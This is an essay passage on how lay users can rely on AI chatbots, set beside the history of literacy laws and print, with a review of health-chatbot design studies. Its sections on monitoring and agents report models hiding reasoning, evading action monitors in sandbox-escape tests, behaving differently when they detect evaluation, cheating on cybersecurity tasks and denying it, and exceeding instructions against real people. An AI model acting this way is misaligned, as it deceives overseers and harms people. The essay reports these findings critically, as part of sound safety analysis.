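The Puritans who founded Massachusetts also began with families. Their 1642 order, reprinted by Lawson in *Massachusetts School Law (April 14, 1642)*, required town officers called selectmen to check whether children could read and understand "the principles of religion & the capitall lawes of this country". The capital laws carried the death penalty, so colonists had a strong practical reason to know them. The selectmen could fine parents and masters who refused to account for their children. With a court's consent, they could also take children from unfit parents and apprentice them to someone else.

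A fuller version appears in *Massachusetts Bay School Law (1642)*, although its wording comes from the colony's legal code of 1648. The law fined households 20 shillings each time they neglected to teach a child to read. Households also had to teach religion every week, and those that couldn't do this could have the children memorise a short catechism instead.

According to the New England Historical Society's *How The Old Deluder Satan Act Made Sure Puritan Children Got Educated*, officials didn't enforce the 1642 order, which is probably why the colony tried something else in 1647. The new law, printed in *Old Deluder Satan Law of 1647*, required every town of 50 households to appoint someone to teach reading and writing to any child who came. A town of 100 families also had to run a grammar school to prepare boys for university. Either the parents or the whole town could pay the teacher,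 and children didn't have to attend.

A town that failed to comply for more than a year owed £5 a year to the nearest school. In a town of 100 families, that was one shilling per family, a twentieth of the fine for one neglectful household, so some towns may have found it cheaper to pay. But a court could check whether a town had a teacher far more easily than selectmen could check what every household taught.

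The legislators did worry about judgement. The law opens with a warning that Satan might hide the meaning of Scripture behind the "false glosses of Saint-seeming deceivers". They responded by keeping up the study of ancient languages, which only a tiny share of children ever reached. Ordinary colonists would learn to read the Bible in English and rely on a few learned men to recognise false interpretations, which is reasonable as long as those men are right.

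### England bans the readers

In 1543, England's Parliament was worried about people who could already read. Henry VIII had authorised an English Bible a few years earlier, and Parliament complained in an act that many of his subjects, especially those "of the lower sorte", had misused it and picked up "naughty and erroneous opinions" (extracts appear in *Documents on the changing status of the English Vernacular, 1500-1540*). The act barred most women, along with craftsmen, apprentices, lower-ranking servants, farmers and labourers, from reading the English Bible even in private, with a penalty of a month in prison.

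Exemptions depended on rank. A noblewoman or gentlewoman could read the Bible to herself but not to others. A gentleman with his own household could have it read aloud to his family, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive. Parliament treated rank as a sign of good judgement. This made the rule simple to state, but it allowed foolish gentlemen to read the Bible and barred thoughtful weavers from doing so.

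The act was also very hard to enforce, since nobody could watch people reading at home. Spartacus Educational's *The Act for the Advancement of the True Religion* recounts that Henry's queen, Catherine Parr, ignored it and studied the scriptures with her ladies. Parliament repealed the act in 1547, the year Henry died.

| Law | What it did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1543 | Barred most people from reading the English Bible | One month in prison |
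| Massachusetts, 1642 | Made parents and masters answer for children's reading | Fines, or loss of the child |
| Massachusetts, 1647 | Made towns provide teachers | £5 a year |
| Sweden, 1686 | Made everyone learn to read and face examination | No Communion, no marriage |

Restrictions lasted much longer where the authorities had more power over the people they restricted. South Carolina, where about 62% of children were enslaved around 1770, banned teaching enslaved people to write. Slaveholders had an obvious motive, because some enslaved people who learned to write forged their own travel passes and escaped (Lynch, *Every Man Able to Read*).

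### Did reading protect people from bad books?

Thomas Jefferson thought that literacy would be enough if the press was free, which was optimistic given the previous two centuries. "Where the press is free, and every man able to read, all is safe," he wrote in an 1816 letter that Lynch quotes.

By the middle of the seventeenth century, people in many parts of Sweden could already read, according to *Sweden*. Yet witch trials raged there around 1670. They began in Dalarna, in the diocese of Västerås, where the surviving registers show an early rise in reading. *The National Church of Sweden* records that the clergy, who taught and tested reading, defended the belief in witchcraft, while a physician, Urban Hjärne, attacked it. Massachusetts hanged 19 people in the Salem witch trials in 1692, fifty years after the colony's first reading law.

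Courts also condemned witches in places where few people could read, so these cases are no evidence that reading made anyone more credulous. They do suggest that reading was little defence when nearly everyone in authority shared the mistake. Later, people who bought morphine syrup for their babies because of a newspaper advertisement could often read well. Reading exposed people to such advertisements as well as to corrections and warnings.

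Schools were slow to teach pupils to question what they read. In the 1880s and 1890s a few American teachers, including Mary Sheldon Barnes, had pupils work from historical documents and draw their own conclusions. In 1933 the English critics F. R. Leavis and Denys Thompson published *Culture and Environment*, a schoolbook that asked pupils to analyze advertisements. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in New York in 1937, gave schools a list of common propaganda tricks, but it closed in 1942. In England, weighing historical sources became a regular classroom exercise only after a national history project began in 1972. These examples are scattered, and individual teachers surely did this earlier, but systematic lessons in questioning texts came some two centuries or more after Sweden's systematic reading lessons.

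### How much did the laws themselves achieve?

Sweden took more than a century to get from the Church Law to nearly universal reading, even though people were examined every year and could be barred from marrying if they failed. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a campaign that teaches children leaves most untaught adults unable to read, so it takes about a lifetime to reach the whole population.

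The campaign also needed suitable books and teachers. In Jukkasjärvi, a Sami parish in the far north, the law had applied for decades before reading spread rapidly in the second half of the eighteenth century. By then the Church had a standard written form of Sami and better books in it, and travelling teachers were visiting children at home.

Compulsion mattered because farming families saw little everyday use for reading and resisted paying for schools. Johansson, who was sympathetic to the Church's aims, conceded that the programme often sank into "coercion and legalism." According to an account published by the Olin Foundation, the Church could not have succeeded without force.

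The authorities had their own reasons for this effort. Johansson saw the campaign mainly as pastoral work, meant to give every parishioner a sound knowledge of the faith. The historians Birgitta Odén and Bengt Sandin saw an attempt at ideological control by a state that needed to mobilise its people for war. Lindmark thinks it could serve both purposes, and the registers support this view, since officials also used them to conscript soldiers and collect taxes. Mass Moments' *April 14, 1642* describes both religious and political motives in Massachusetts too. Readers may still have benefited, but the authorities tested them on what they wanted people to know.

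It is harder to say how much of the rise in reading came from the laws, because religion, trade and cheaper books also encouraged it. Sweden offers a useful comparison because the Church there required reading but not writing. Reading reached every social class, while before the nineteenth century only a few men in the countryside could write. If trade had been the main cause, both skills should have spread together, since merchants need both. In the southern province of Scania, craftsmen and farmers who owned their land were four times as likely to be able to write as poorer people. Parish schools often taught reading free but charged for writing.

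That is good evidence that the Church's campaign had an effect that trade alone would not have had. It can't separate the effect of the law from that of religion, because devout families would have wanted their children to read the Bible whether or not a priest was coming to check. Reading is also easier and cheaper to teach than writing, which would explain some of the gap.

The evidence from New England is weaker. Historians have mostly had to estimate literacy there by counting how many people signed legal documents and how many made a mark. Lynch reports the historian Kenneth Lockridge's estimates that about 60% of white men were literate in 1650–1670, 85% around 1760 and 90% by about 1790. Many of the men in the first group had been children before 1642, so the law can't explain why those men could sign. Lockridge credited the town schools with part of the later rise, but schools multiplied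 as settlements grew denser and trade expanded.

His estimates for women rise from 31% to only 48%. These figures probably understate how many women could read, because schools taught reading first and often never taught girls to write. Almost all women born around 1810 were literate, partly because more women were becoming schoolteachers, a job that required reading and writing.

Many people who lacked these skills managed by other means. According to the Finnish historian Nils Erik Villstrand, few people in the Swedish countryside could write, but most knew a neighbour who could do it for them. *Elementary Literacy on the Eve of the Industrial Revolution*, a study of rural New England, argues that illiteracy "incapacitated no one" in early America, though that can hardly have been true of someone cheated over a contract they couldn't read.

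## Where does the comparison with print break down?

AI lacks some of the features that made errors in print easy to find and correct. This limits the comparison between the two, for which several scholars have made a careful case. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI might come to rely on it once it has institutions like those around print, just as people who know nothing about printing can rely on books.

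### The case for the comparison

Farrell and colleagues describe large AI models as a cultural and social technology. A cultural technology, such as writing or internet search, lets people use information that others have gathered. A social technology, such as a market, condenses a huge amount of information into something people can act on. They give the example of a price. Harvests, wages and shipping costs all affect the price of coffee, but a shopper can use the price without knowing any of this.

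On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants' letters, and doesn't need to understand the model any more than the shopper needs to understand coffee farming. Both still need protection when the technology goes wrong. Besides the institutions that grew up around print, Farrell and colleagues mention deposit insurance, which means savers don't have to judge whether their bank is sound.

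Simplified information can also hide unfairness. In *Nature's Metropolis*, the historian William Cronon describes how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and farmers struggled to explain how the system cheated them. Farrell and colleagues expect AI models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. A lay user often can't tell whether their situation is rare.

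The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In their account, developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so society has many chances to intervene after developers release a model.

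For example, they point out that doctors who use AI still face malpractice claims, professional codes and rules on medical devices. That is reassuring for a doctor's patients, but when someone asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, no doctor is involved, so malpractice claims and professional codes don't apply.

### Errors that only one person sees

When Nathaniel Bowditch found a wrong figure in Moore's navigation tables, his correction was useful to everyone who owned the book. A chatbot writes each answer for one person. If a user catches a mistake, there is no list of errata to add it to, and the next person who asks may get a different answer.

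This also makes errors harder to find. An expert can check a printed figure once and know whether it is wrong in the whole edition. Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in a hundred, at random. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a tester would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Even that would test only one wording of the question.

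A book gives the same answer every time, so nobody has to measure its consistency separately from its accuracy. An AI system can be accurate on average but inconsistent from one run to the next. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind.

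However, some of a chatbot's errors come from its training and recur whenever anyone asks a similar question, much as a misprint recurs in every copy of a book. Testers can find these more easily than random errors, and a correction can help everyone. But the developer usually holds the conversations, so outsiders have trouble seeing which errors recur, whereas anyone with a copy of Moore's book could check his figures.

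### Who stands behind the answer?

Chatbot users are better off than many early readers in one respect, because the company's name is normally on the screen. A reader in 1660 might have had only the name of a fictitious publisher, Pierre Marteau.

An author decides what a book will say, and an editor can object before it is printed. When a chatbot misleads a user, nobody at the company behind it chose the misleading sentence, and the user is usually the first person to read it. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025) describes a large model as creating a relationship between its user and the people who wrote the documents it learned from, and notes that people with the right access can trace and measure that relationship. An ordinary user has no such access, and a list of a thousand people who each slightly influenced an answer would be little help in finding someone to correct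 it.

Courts can still hold a company responsible for its chatbot, as the Air Canada case showed. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The error was easy to prove because the airline's own website gave the correct rule. Many questions have no such official answer, so a mistake can be much harder to prove.

### Conventions need time to settle

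A reader who learned to use an index in 1600 could use the same skill for life. AI changes much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

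At METR's current rate, AI time horizons grow roughly tenfold each year. The Oxford medical trial appeared sixteen months after its researchers finished collecting data, and at that rate time horizons would grow more than twentyfold in the interval. Research on how people use AI therefore risks describing products that have already changed a great deal.

The doubling rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons themselves were less certain. The people METR recruited for harder tasks may have been more skilled, and the reanalysis did not test whether this biased the results.

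It is less clear how well such tests represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that performance in everyday use is improving at the same rate as performance on METR's tests.

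Lay users also have to relearn only part of what they know when a model improves. They still type a question into a box, much as they did in 2022, but their sense of what the chatbot gets wrong goes out of date. Someone who learned to distrust an early chatbot's arithmetic may now be checking sums that are nearly always right, while failing to notice that the chatbot didn't ask about their medicines.

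Narayanan and Kapoor add that early internet users had more time to learn. Because computers were expensive and connections slow, many people practised at work or at a friend's house before going online at home. New AI features can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and each person has to decide whether to use them.

Fast deployment can help lay users too. ChatGPT's "thinking" models spend longer reasoning before they answer, but almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically. People benefited without having to learn which model suited which question.

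The rules for developers are also lagging behind the technology. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems. AISI wants to develop better practices with companies, and these could later inform formal standards. That is quick by the standards of print. England didn't charter its printers' guild until 1557, about a century after Gutenberg, but presses then still worked much like his.

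### Specialists are finding AI harder to monitor

Readers could ignore how a press worked partly because printers understood it. A printer who saw the same damaged letter on every copy could look for the faulty piece of type. AI developers can't trace most errors this directly, so they rely partly on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that many monitoring methods are new and that specialists don't yet understand their limits well.

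One important way to oversee a model is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers or acts. In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and warned that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken unless developers intervened. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on were already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

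For example, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best of the tested models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. If a model can do more without written working, someone who reads that working may miss more of what led to the answer.

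AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, these results don't show how often models evade monitoring in ordinary use.

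OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. They call their measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

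Training may also be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning that is informative about their final output. This made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that developers of the largest models will use the method or that it will work as well for them.

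People don't always need to know how something works to show that it is safe. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before researchers explained how it relieves pain. They could learn from patients' results, because a tablet works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass and still be unsafe in use.

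Outside experts also face secrecy. Bowditch needed only a copy of Moore's book and enough mathematics to recalculate it. METR received unusually extensive access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check much of the evidence.

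### What AI can do that a book can't

Unlike a medical handbook, a chatbot can ask whether its user takes a water tablet, and this may be its greatest advantage over print. It can also explain an unfamiliar word, translate a passage or give a shorter answer to someone in pain. These improvements are important because lay readers have always struggled with books written for somebody else. However, the models in Hua and colleagues' tests often gave advice before asking questions.

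However, answers adapted to each user are harder to compare than copies of a handbook, which all contain the same text. If two neighbours ask about the same medicine and get different answers, they may not know whether the difference reflects their health, their wording or a mistake.

AI can also check its own work much more cheaply than people can. A developer could have a model answer a question twice and compare the results, as Nevil Maskelyne's comparer did for the *Nautical Almanac*. But two runs of one model may share an error from training, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Checking the answer against a calculator, a database or another outside source is safer.

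Self-checking works best when there is a clear right answer. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many lay users' questions require both checkable answers and judgement. A chatbot might check a dose against a reliable database and still judge poorly whether the person should see a doctor.

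Finally, a developer can correct a chatbot for everyone overnight, whereas William Lambarde had to ask his readers to correct their copies by hand, and some presumably never did. But a central update can spread a new mistake just as quickly, and users may not know that anything has changed. Firmin Didot could correct one number on a printing plate without changing the others, but retraining a model to fix one answer may change many more, so developers also have to test the answers that were already right.

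### Are large models agents?

Farrell and colleagues' argument rests on the claim that large models are not intelligent agents. Shalizi writes that the models "aren't agents with beliefs, desires and intentions" and do not reason or plan. He thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as worrying that a library card catalogue will run wild.

This description was questionable in 2025 and is harder to defend now. The mathematics results are strong evidence that models can do at least some kinds of reasoning. Models also take actions through software. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

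A more serious incident happened during AISI's own testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which testers gave agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls. It described the incident as one of several across the industry in which agents did things their operators hadn't intended.

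None of this proves that the models have beliefs or desires. Shalizi could reply that they are still producing likely continuations of text, some of which are commands that a computer carries out. But safety doesn't depend on settling that question. An AI system with the right tools can contact a stranger or alter a website, which a card catalogue can't do, whatever is written on its cards.

Much of Farrell and colleagues' argument holds without the claim about agents. Models still depend on what people have written, and it will still take sustained effort to build institutions that limit the models' harms. Farrell and colleagues' warning about the economics of information also holds. Companies that distribute information profit from getting it cheaply, while the people who produce it need to earn a living. If chatbots take readers away from publishers without paying the publishers, users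 and chatbots may have fewer good sources to check.

The comparison with print is weaker when used to decide which institutions AI needs. Editors and peer reviewers can stop a bad text before publication, and libel courts can deal with it afterwards, but an AI agent can do harm in seconds without publishing anything. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future AI might be more like an agent, but treated this as a separate debate about hypothetical systems. By 2026, though, the same model could answer one person's question and take actions for another.

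### If AI becomes far more capable

Some people think that comparing AI with print misses the greatest danger. *AI 2027*, as Farrell (2025) summarises it in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, describes companies using AI to speed up AI research until the systems exceed human intelligence and begin to escape human control. Such a system could harm people who had never used it, and a careful expert would be no safer than a novice. The rate of bad outcomes, *r(s)*, would be unacceptably high for everyone and would hardly vary with skill, so teaching people to write better requests would do almost nothing to reduce it.

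Recent evidence has made some of these people more concerned. METR's study at Anthropic suggested that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of progress there. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He was less sure that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

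Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would have such extreme effects, because better technical design can't remove outside obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), and that control doesn't seem particularly hard. AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that control is harder than they think. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

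They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity test, AI outperformed professional canvassers. This makes the prediction less convincing but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their original essay, calls for urgent technical progress on alignment as well as better governance. This is reasonable even to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since agents have already exceeded their instructions. But progress on alignment would not replace the work of making ordinary answers safe. A model fully under its developer's control could still fail to ask the woman with the sore knee about her water tablet.

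## What can design do in place of user knowledge?

The woman with the sore knee doesn't know that her water tablet matters, but the people who design a chatbot can. To protect people who may not understand a danger, safety engineers remove the hazard if they can, put a guard in front of it if they can't, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. A furniture workshop, for example, could buy its timber ready cut, fit a guard over the saw blade, or put a warning sign beside the saw.

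*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, ranks five types of safety measwures by how well they generally work, from most to least effective: elimination, substitution (such as using a less toxic chemical), engineering controls, administrative controls (such as rules and training), and protective equipment. A blade guard protects a tired apprentice as well as an experienced carpenter, but a sign protects only people who read it and act on it.

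The EU's AI Act sets a similar order for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 9*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. The training is for "deployers", mostly organisations that use such a system in their work. Someone asking about ibuprofen at home isn't a deployer, so the training requirement doesn't cover her.

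Here is what each level could look like for her question, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?"

| Level | What the product does | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Asks what else she takes before it answers, or reads her list of medicines from the pharmacy with her permission | Answer questions about herself |
| Guard against it | Looks up the combination in a medicines database and blocks a reassuring answer if there is a known danger | Nothing |
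| Warn | Adds "AI can make mistakes, so check with a professional" | Notice the warning, decide that it applies to her and find a pharmacist |

The hazard is advice that leaves out a fact the answer depends on. Refusing all questions about medicines wouldn't remove the hazard, because she might then take the ibuprofen without any advice. The guard, a database that flags drug interactions, also depends on the level above it, because it can't flag a clash with a tablet that nobody has mentioned.

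### Asking before answering

In a context-seeking design, the AI asks the user for missing facts before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies of this design at Google, in which 163 people asked about their own health.

In the first study, 10 people with unexplained symptoms tried two prototypes. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred the second prototype. One woman explained that working out how much information to give was sometimes one of her main problems.

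The second study, with 11 people, went less well. The AI gave long answers and didn't always put its questions in the same place, and only one person in ten answered a question directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one man thought they were rhetorical. The researchers therefore tried putting the answer in a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. Of the 12 people in the third study, six preferred this layout and four a single column.

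The fourth study compared the finished design, Wayfinding AI, with Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people used both, in random order, without knowing which was which. In the conversations they shared, Gemini's first reply contained no question 90% of the time, while Wayfinding AI's contained a specific question 88% of the time. People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and its questions more relevant. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or future use.

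None of the four studies measured whether people reached a correct conclusion or made a better decision. Sayres and colleagues told participants not to act on what the AI told them. The two AIs in the last study also had different layouts, so some of the preference may have come from the columns rather than the questions.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy, in a much larger experiment at Google. The experiment randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two let the AI choose its own questions. A version succeeded with a user if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

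The versions with standard questions succeeded 77.5% of the time and those with the AI's own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did better than the version that let the user lead, by an average of 27.57% according to Breda and colleagues. The user-led version succeeded about 59% of the time if that figure is relative, or about 47% if it means percentage points.

This is the best evidence that a product can make up for what users don't know to mention. It also suggests that developers needn't wait for a model that always asks the right questions, because a fixed list of questions worked at least as well. But the list would have to suit the task, since questions about where a pain is and when it started would not reveal that someone takes a water tablet.

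Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out people who never saw a doctor. Breda and colleagues also scored the AI's list, not what people did after reading it. In the Oxford trial, many users failed to write down a relevant condition even after the chatbot mentioned it, and better questions from the chatbot wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

### A clinic study with a doctor watching

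Google has also tested an AI interviewer, AMIE, on patients who were about to see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers analysed the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

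AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 88 of the 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or distressed, but no doctor had to.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a system that needs stopping a few times in every hundred. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

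The supervision made it reasonable to show an AI's diagnoses to real patients, but the safety record reflects AMIE and a doctor together. A person using a chatbot at home would not have had the doctor's help. The supervising doctors spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. The doctor also talked to each patient afterwards to deal with any errors.

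Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been with a paper questionnaire or no preparation at all. Doctors did rate AMIE's treatment plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no clear difference in safety, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had access to AMIE's conversation before making their plans, so the two sets weren't independent.

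Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. It therefore supports using AMIE to prepare fairly low-risk patients for an appointment, but provides little evidence about whether an unsupervised chatbot would send the right people to hospital.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also protect users by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, though this loses some correct answers and can annoy users. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health and law, with replies prepared in advance. Some replies were true, some were false and, for most participants, a few were refusals.

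People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. They were more satisfied with the false answers, even though they rated these as less accurate than the true ones. A short explanation, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised the rating for refusals to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no clear difference when four were.

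Participants also rated the cautious AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. A company that tunes its models to please users therefore has a reason to let the models guess. But the participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers, so people might appreciate a refusal more when the question is about their own health.

How sure should a model be before it answers? Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *c*. A model whose chance of being right is *p* should answer only if the expected benefit is positive:

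*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 75% sure before answering, and if it does 99 times as much harm, at least 99% sure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's decisions to decline depended far more on its confidence than on how hard the question was. It declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold might be sensible in a quiz but would be much too low for advice about doses.

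A threshold is also less useful if the conversation can shift it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests how models respond to evidence after different earlier turns. When the evidence was neutral and the assistant had already given a confident answer, Google's Gemma model declined to answer 32 percentage points less often than with no earlier hint. When a user had insisted on a claim, OpenAI's gpt-oss declined 41 points more often. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain some of that increase. Still, if two people asked the same question, one could get an answer and the other a refusal because their conversations had begun differently.

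### Checking answers and narrowing the task

Software can check a draft answer against a trusted source before anyone sees it. This is safer than showing users the source and expecting them to check the answer themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors who assess skin conditions received AI answers with passages from the sources. The researchers hadn't told them that some answers and citations were wrong, and the doctors sometimes relied on the wrong ones. Lay readers would probably be even less likely to notice the errors.

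A stronger safeguard is to let the model handle the language but not the medical decision. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes such a system for deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The model picks the relevant guideline from a set written for telephone and online health services, then interprets the patient's own words as answers to the guideline's questions. Fixed rules select the advice attached to the first question answered "yes". Anyone reviewing the case can see which question led to the advice.

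The system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model on its own. It sent 2% of cases to more urgent care than they needed, compared with 44% for the model alone. The comparison may be unfair to the model alone if the correct answers came from the same guidelines the system was built around. But a health service that has agreed to follow certain guidelines has good reason to want a product that follows them.

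*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) takes a similar approach with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The system followed a flowchart correctly in 99.1% of tests. When it had to find the right flowchart, it ranked that chart among its top three choices 95.3% of the time. Even if it always chose correctly among those three, about one conversation in twenty would begin with the wrong flowchart, and following that chart correctly wouldn't help. The conversations were also simulated, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial.

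Both systems are safer partly because they are designed to do less than a general chatbot. A tester can work through 100 flowcharts but not every possible question about health. An AI prescriber being tested in Utah is even narrower, since it can prescribe only from a short list of acne treatments.

Users don't always stay within the limits, though. In the Boston study, two people booked appointments for permitted problems, but one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem. The researchers removed both from the study. A commercial product would need to recognise such a change of subject and direct the person to suitable help.

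### Showing uncertainty and giving warnings

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at recognising a model's correct answers when its wording matched its confidence. Nahar and colleagues cite another study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to rely on them. Such phrases are useful if the AI uses them for answers that are likely to be wrong.

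In the Boston study, AMIE became more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not it was heading towards the right diagnosis. A label showing that confidence would have reassured patients with a wrong diagnosis about as much as patients with a right one.

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is weaker than a confidence label because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. It can remind people to be careful but doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Still, Nahar and colleagues cite experiments in which people were better at recognising false AI answers when they had a warning or the results of a web search.

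Web browsers provide much larger tests of warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued to a site about 70% of the time when Chrome warned that it couldn't verify the site's encryption, and 33% of the time when Firefox gave the same kind of warning. The gap suggests that design matters, though even Firefox's warning didn't stop a third of people. Some of them were probably right to continue, because many such warnings came from harmless errors in how a site was set up.

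People learn to ignore warnings when many are false alarms. *CARE-Bench* cites research which found that doctors often override software alerts about medicines, and that many of those alerts are inappropriate. It also cites the ChatGPT Health test, in which the chatbot recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Someone repeatedly told to seek care for minor problems may ignore that advice when a problem is serious.

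Warnings can also make the advice hard to find. If a reply combines home remedies, signs of an emergency and several questions, a lay user may not know what to do now. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 36% of US adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. For an unclear symptom, it recommends a few specific questions and a brief safety note instead of a long reply meant to cover everything.

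### When the user can't take precautions

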